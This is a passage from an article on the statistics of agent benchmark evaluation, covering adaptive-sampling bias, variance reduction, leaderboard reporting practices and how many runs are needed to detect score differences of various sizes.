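Nobody knows in advance which tasks are unstable, and using early runs to find them can bias the score. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time, and an experimenter runs it twice, stops if the two results agree, and otherwise adds eight more attempts. The observed success rate averages 88%, because two early successes end the measurement far more often than two early failures.

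Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this bias in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*. Their method gives every task the same small number of pilot attempts and uses the results to decide how many more attempts, at least one, each task gets. It then averages the pilot and new attempts separately and combines the two averages with weights fixed before the evaluation. Compared with giving every task the same number of attempts, this reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with a budget of 8 attempts per task and by 33.6% with 64. Perfect knowledge of the success rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

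They tested the method on six Qwen models answering mathematics, science and programming questions, not on agents. With the three to five attempts per task common on agent benchmarks, the saving would probably be smaller still. Estimates of instability from other models could help. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, estimated each task's variance from 16 responses by each of four models and gave the more variable tasks more responses.

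### What leaderboards and papers report

Agent benchmark results reported in 2026 are based on anywhere from a single run to 20 attempts per task. The setup description on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard gives the harness version and how the temperature is set, but not the number of runs or a margin of error. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard shows a margin of error from five attempts per task, and Microsoft based its Thinkingbox scores on 20.

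Research papers often repeat only part of an experiment. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 107 planning and scheduling tasks, averaging three runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro but running the others only once. Kimi K2.6 scored 27.10% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.17%, a difference of one task. If the average within-task variance is 0.1, a single run on this benchmark has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the order of these two models could easily be due to chance.

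*PhysDesignBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of engineering design, repeated one configuration three times on all 26 of its tasks. It reports variation between whole runs, within tasks and between tasks separately, so readers can see what each margin of error covers. But the other configurations may be more or less stable than this one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says three to five runs per task are common practice, and Jarmak calls three a workable minimum. With s at 1.5 points, three runs of each agent can reliably detect a difference of 3.4 points, and five runs a difference of 2.7. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where s is 3.5 points, five runs can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Three to five runs are therefore enough to detect a large improvement, but not to support the two- or three-point gaps that many comparisons rely on.

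Publishing the result of every attempt would be more useful than any single error bar. Readers could then calculate the margin of error for the same tasks or for tasks in general, and make paired comparisons with other agents.

### Runs needed for each purpose

The table uses 95% margins and, for comparisons, 80% power. The two values of s are typical of SWE-bench Verified (1.5 points) and of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (3.5 points).

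| Purpose | Quantity to report | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the run-to-run spread | s, from tasks whose results differ between runs | 2, with more on other days to look for shared disturbances |
| Measure one agent on a fixed list to within ±1 point | Average score with a margin of 1.96s/√n | 9 if s is 1.5, 48 if s is 3.5 |
| Detect a 2-point difference on a fixed list | Difference in average score, with both agents run side by side | 9 of each agent if s is 1.5, 49 if s is 3.5 |
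| Detect a 1-point difference on a fixed list | The same | 36 of each agent if s is 1.5, 193 if s is 3.5 |
| Estimate success on similar tasks in general | Average score with a standard error across tasks, or across groups of related tasks | 1 on as many tasks as possible, and more only when new tasks are unavailable or expensive |
| Measure success on one particular task to within ±10 points | That task's success rate with a Wilson interval | About 100 attempts at the task |
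| Measure how often an agent succeeds k times in a row | pass^k | At least k, and preferably several times k |
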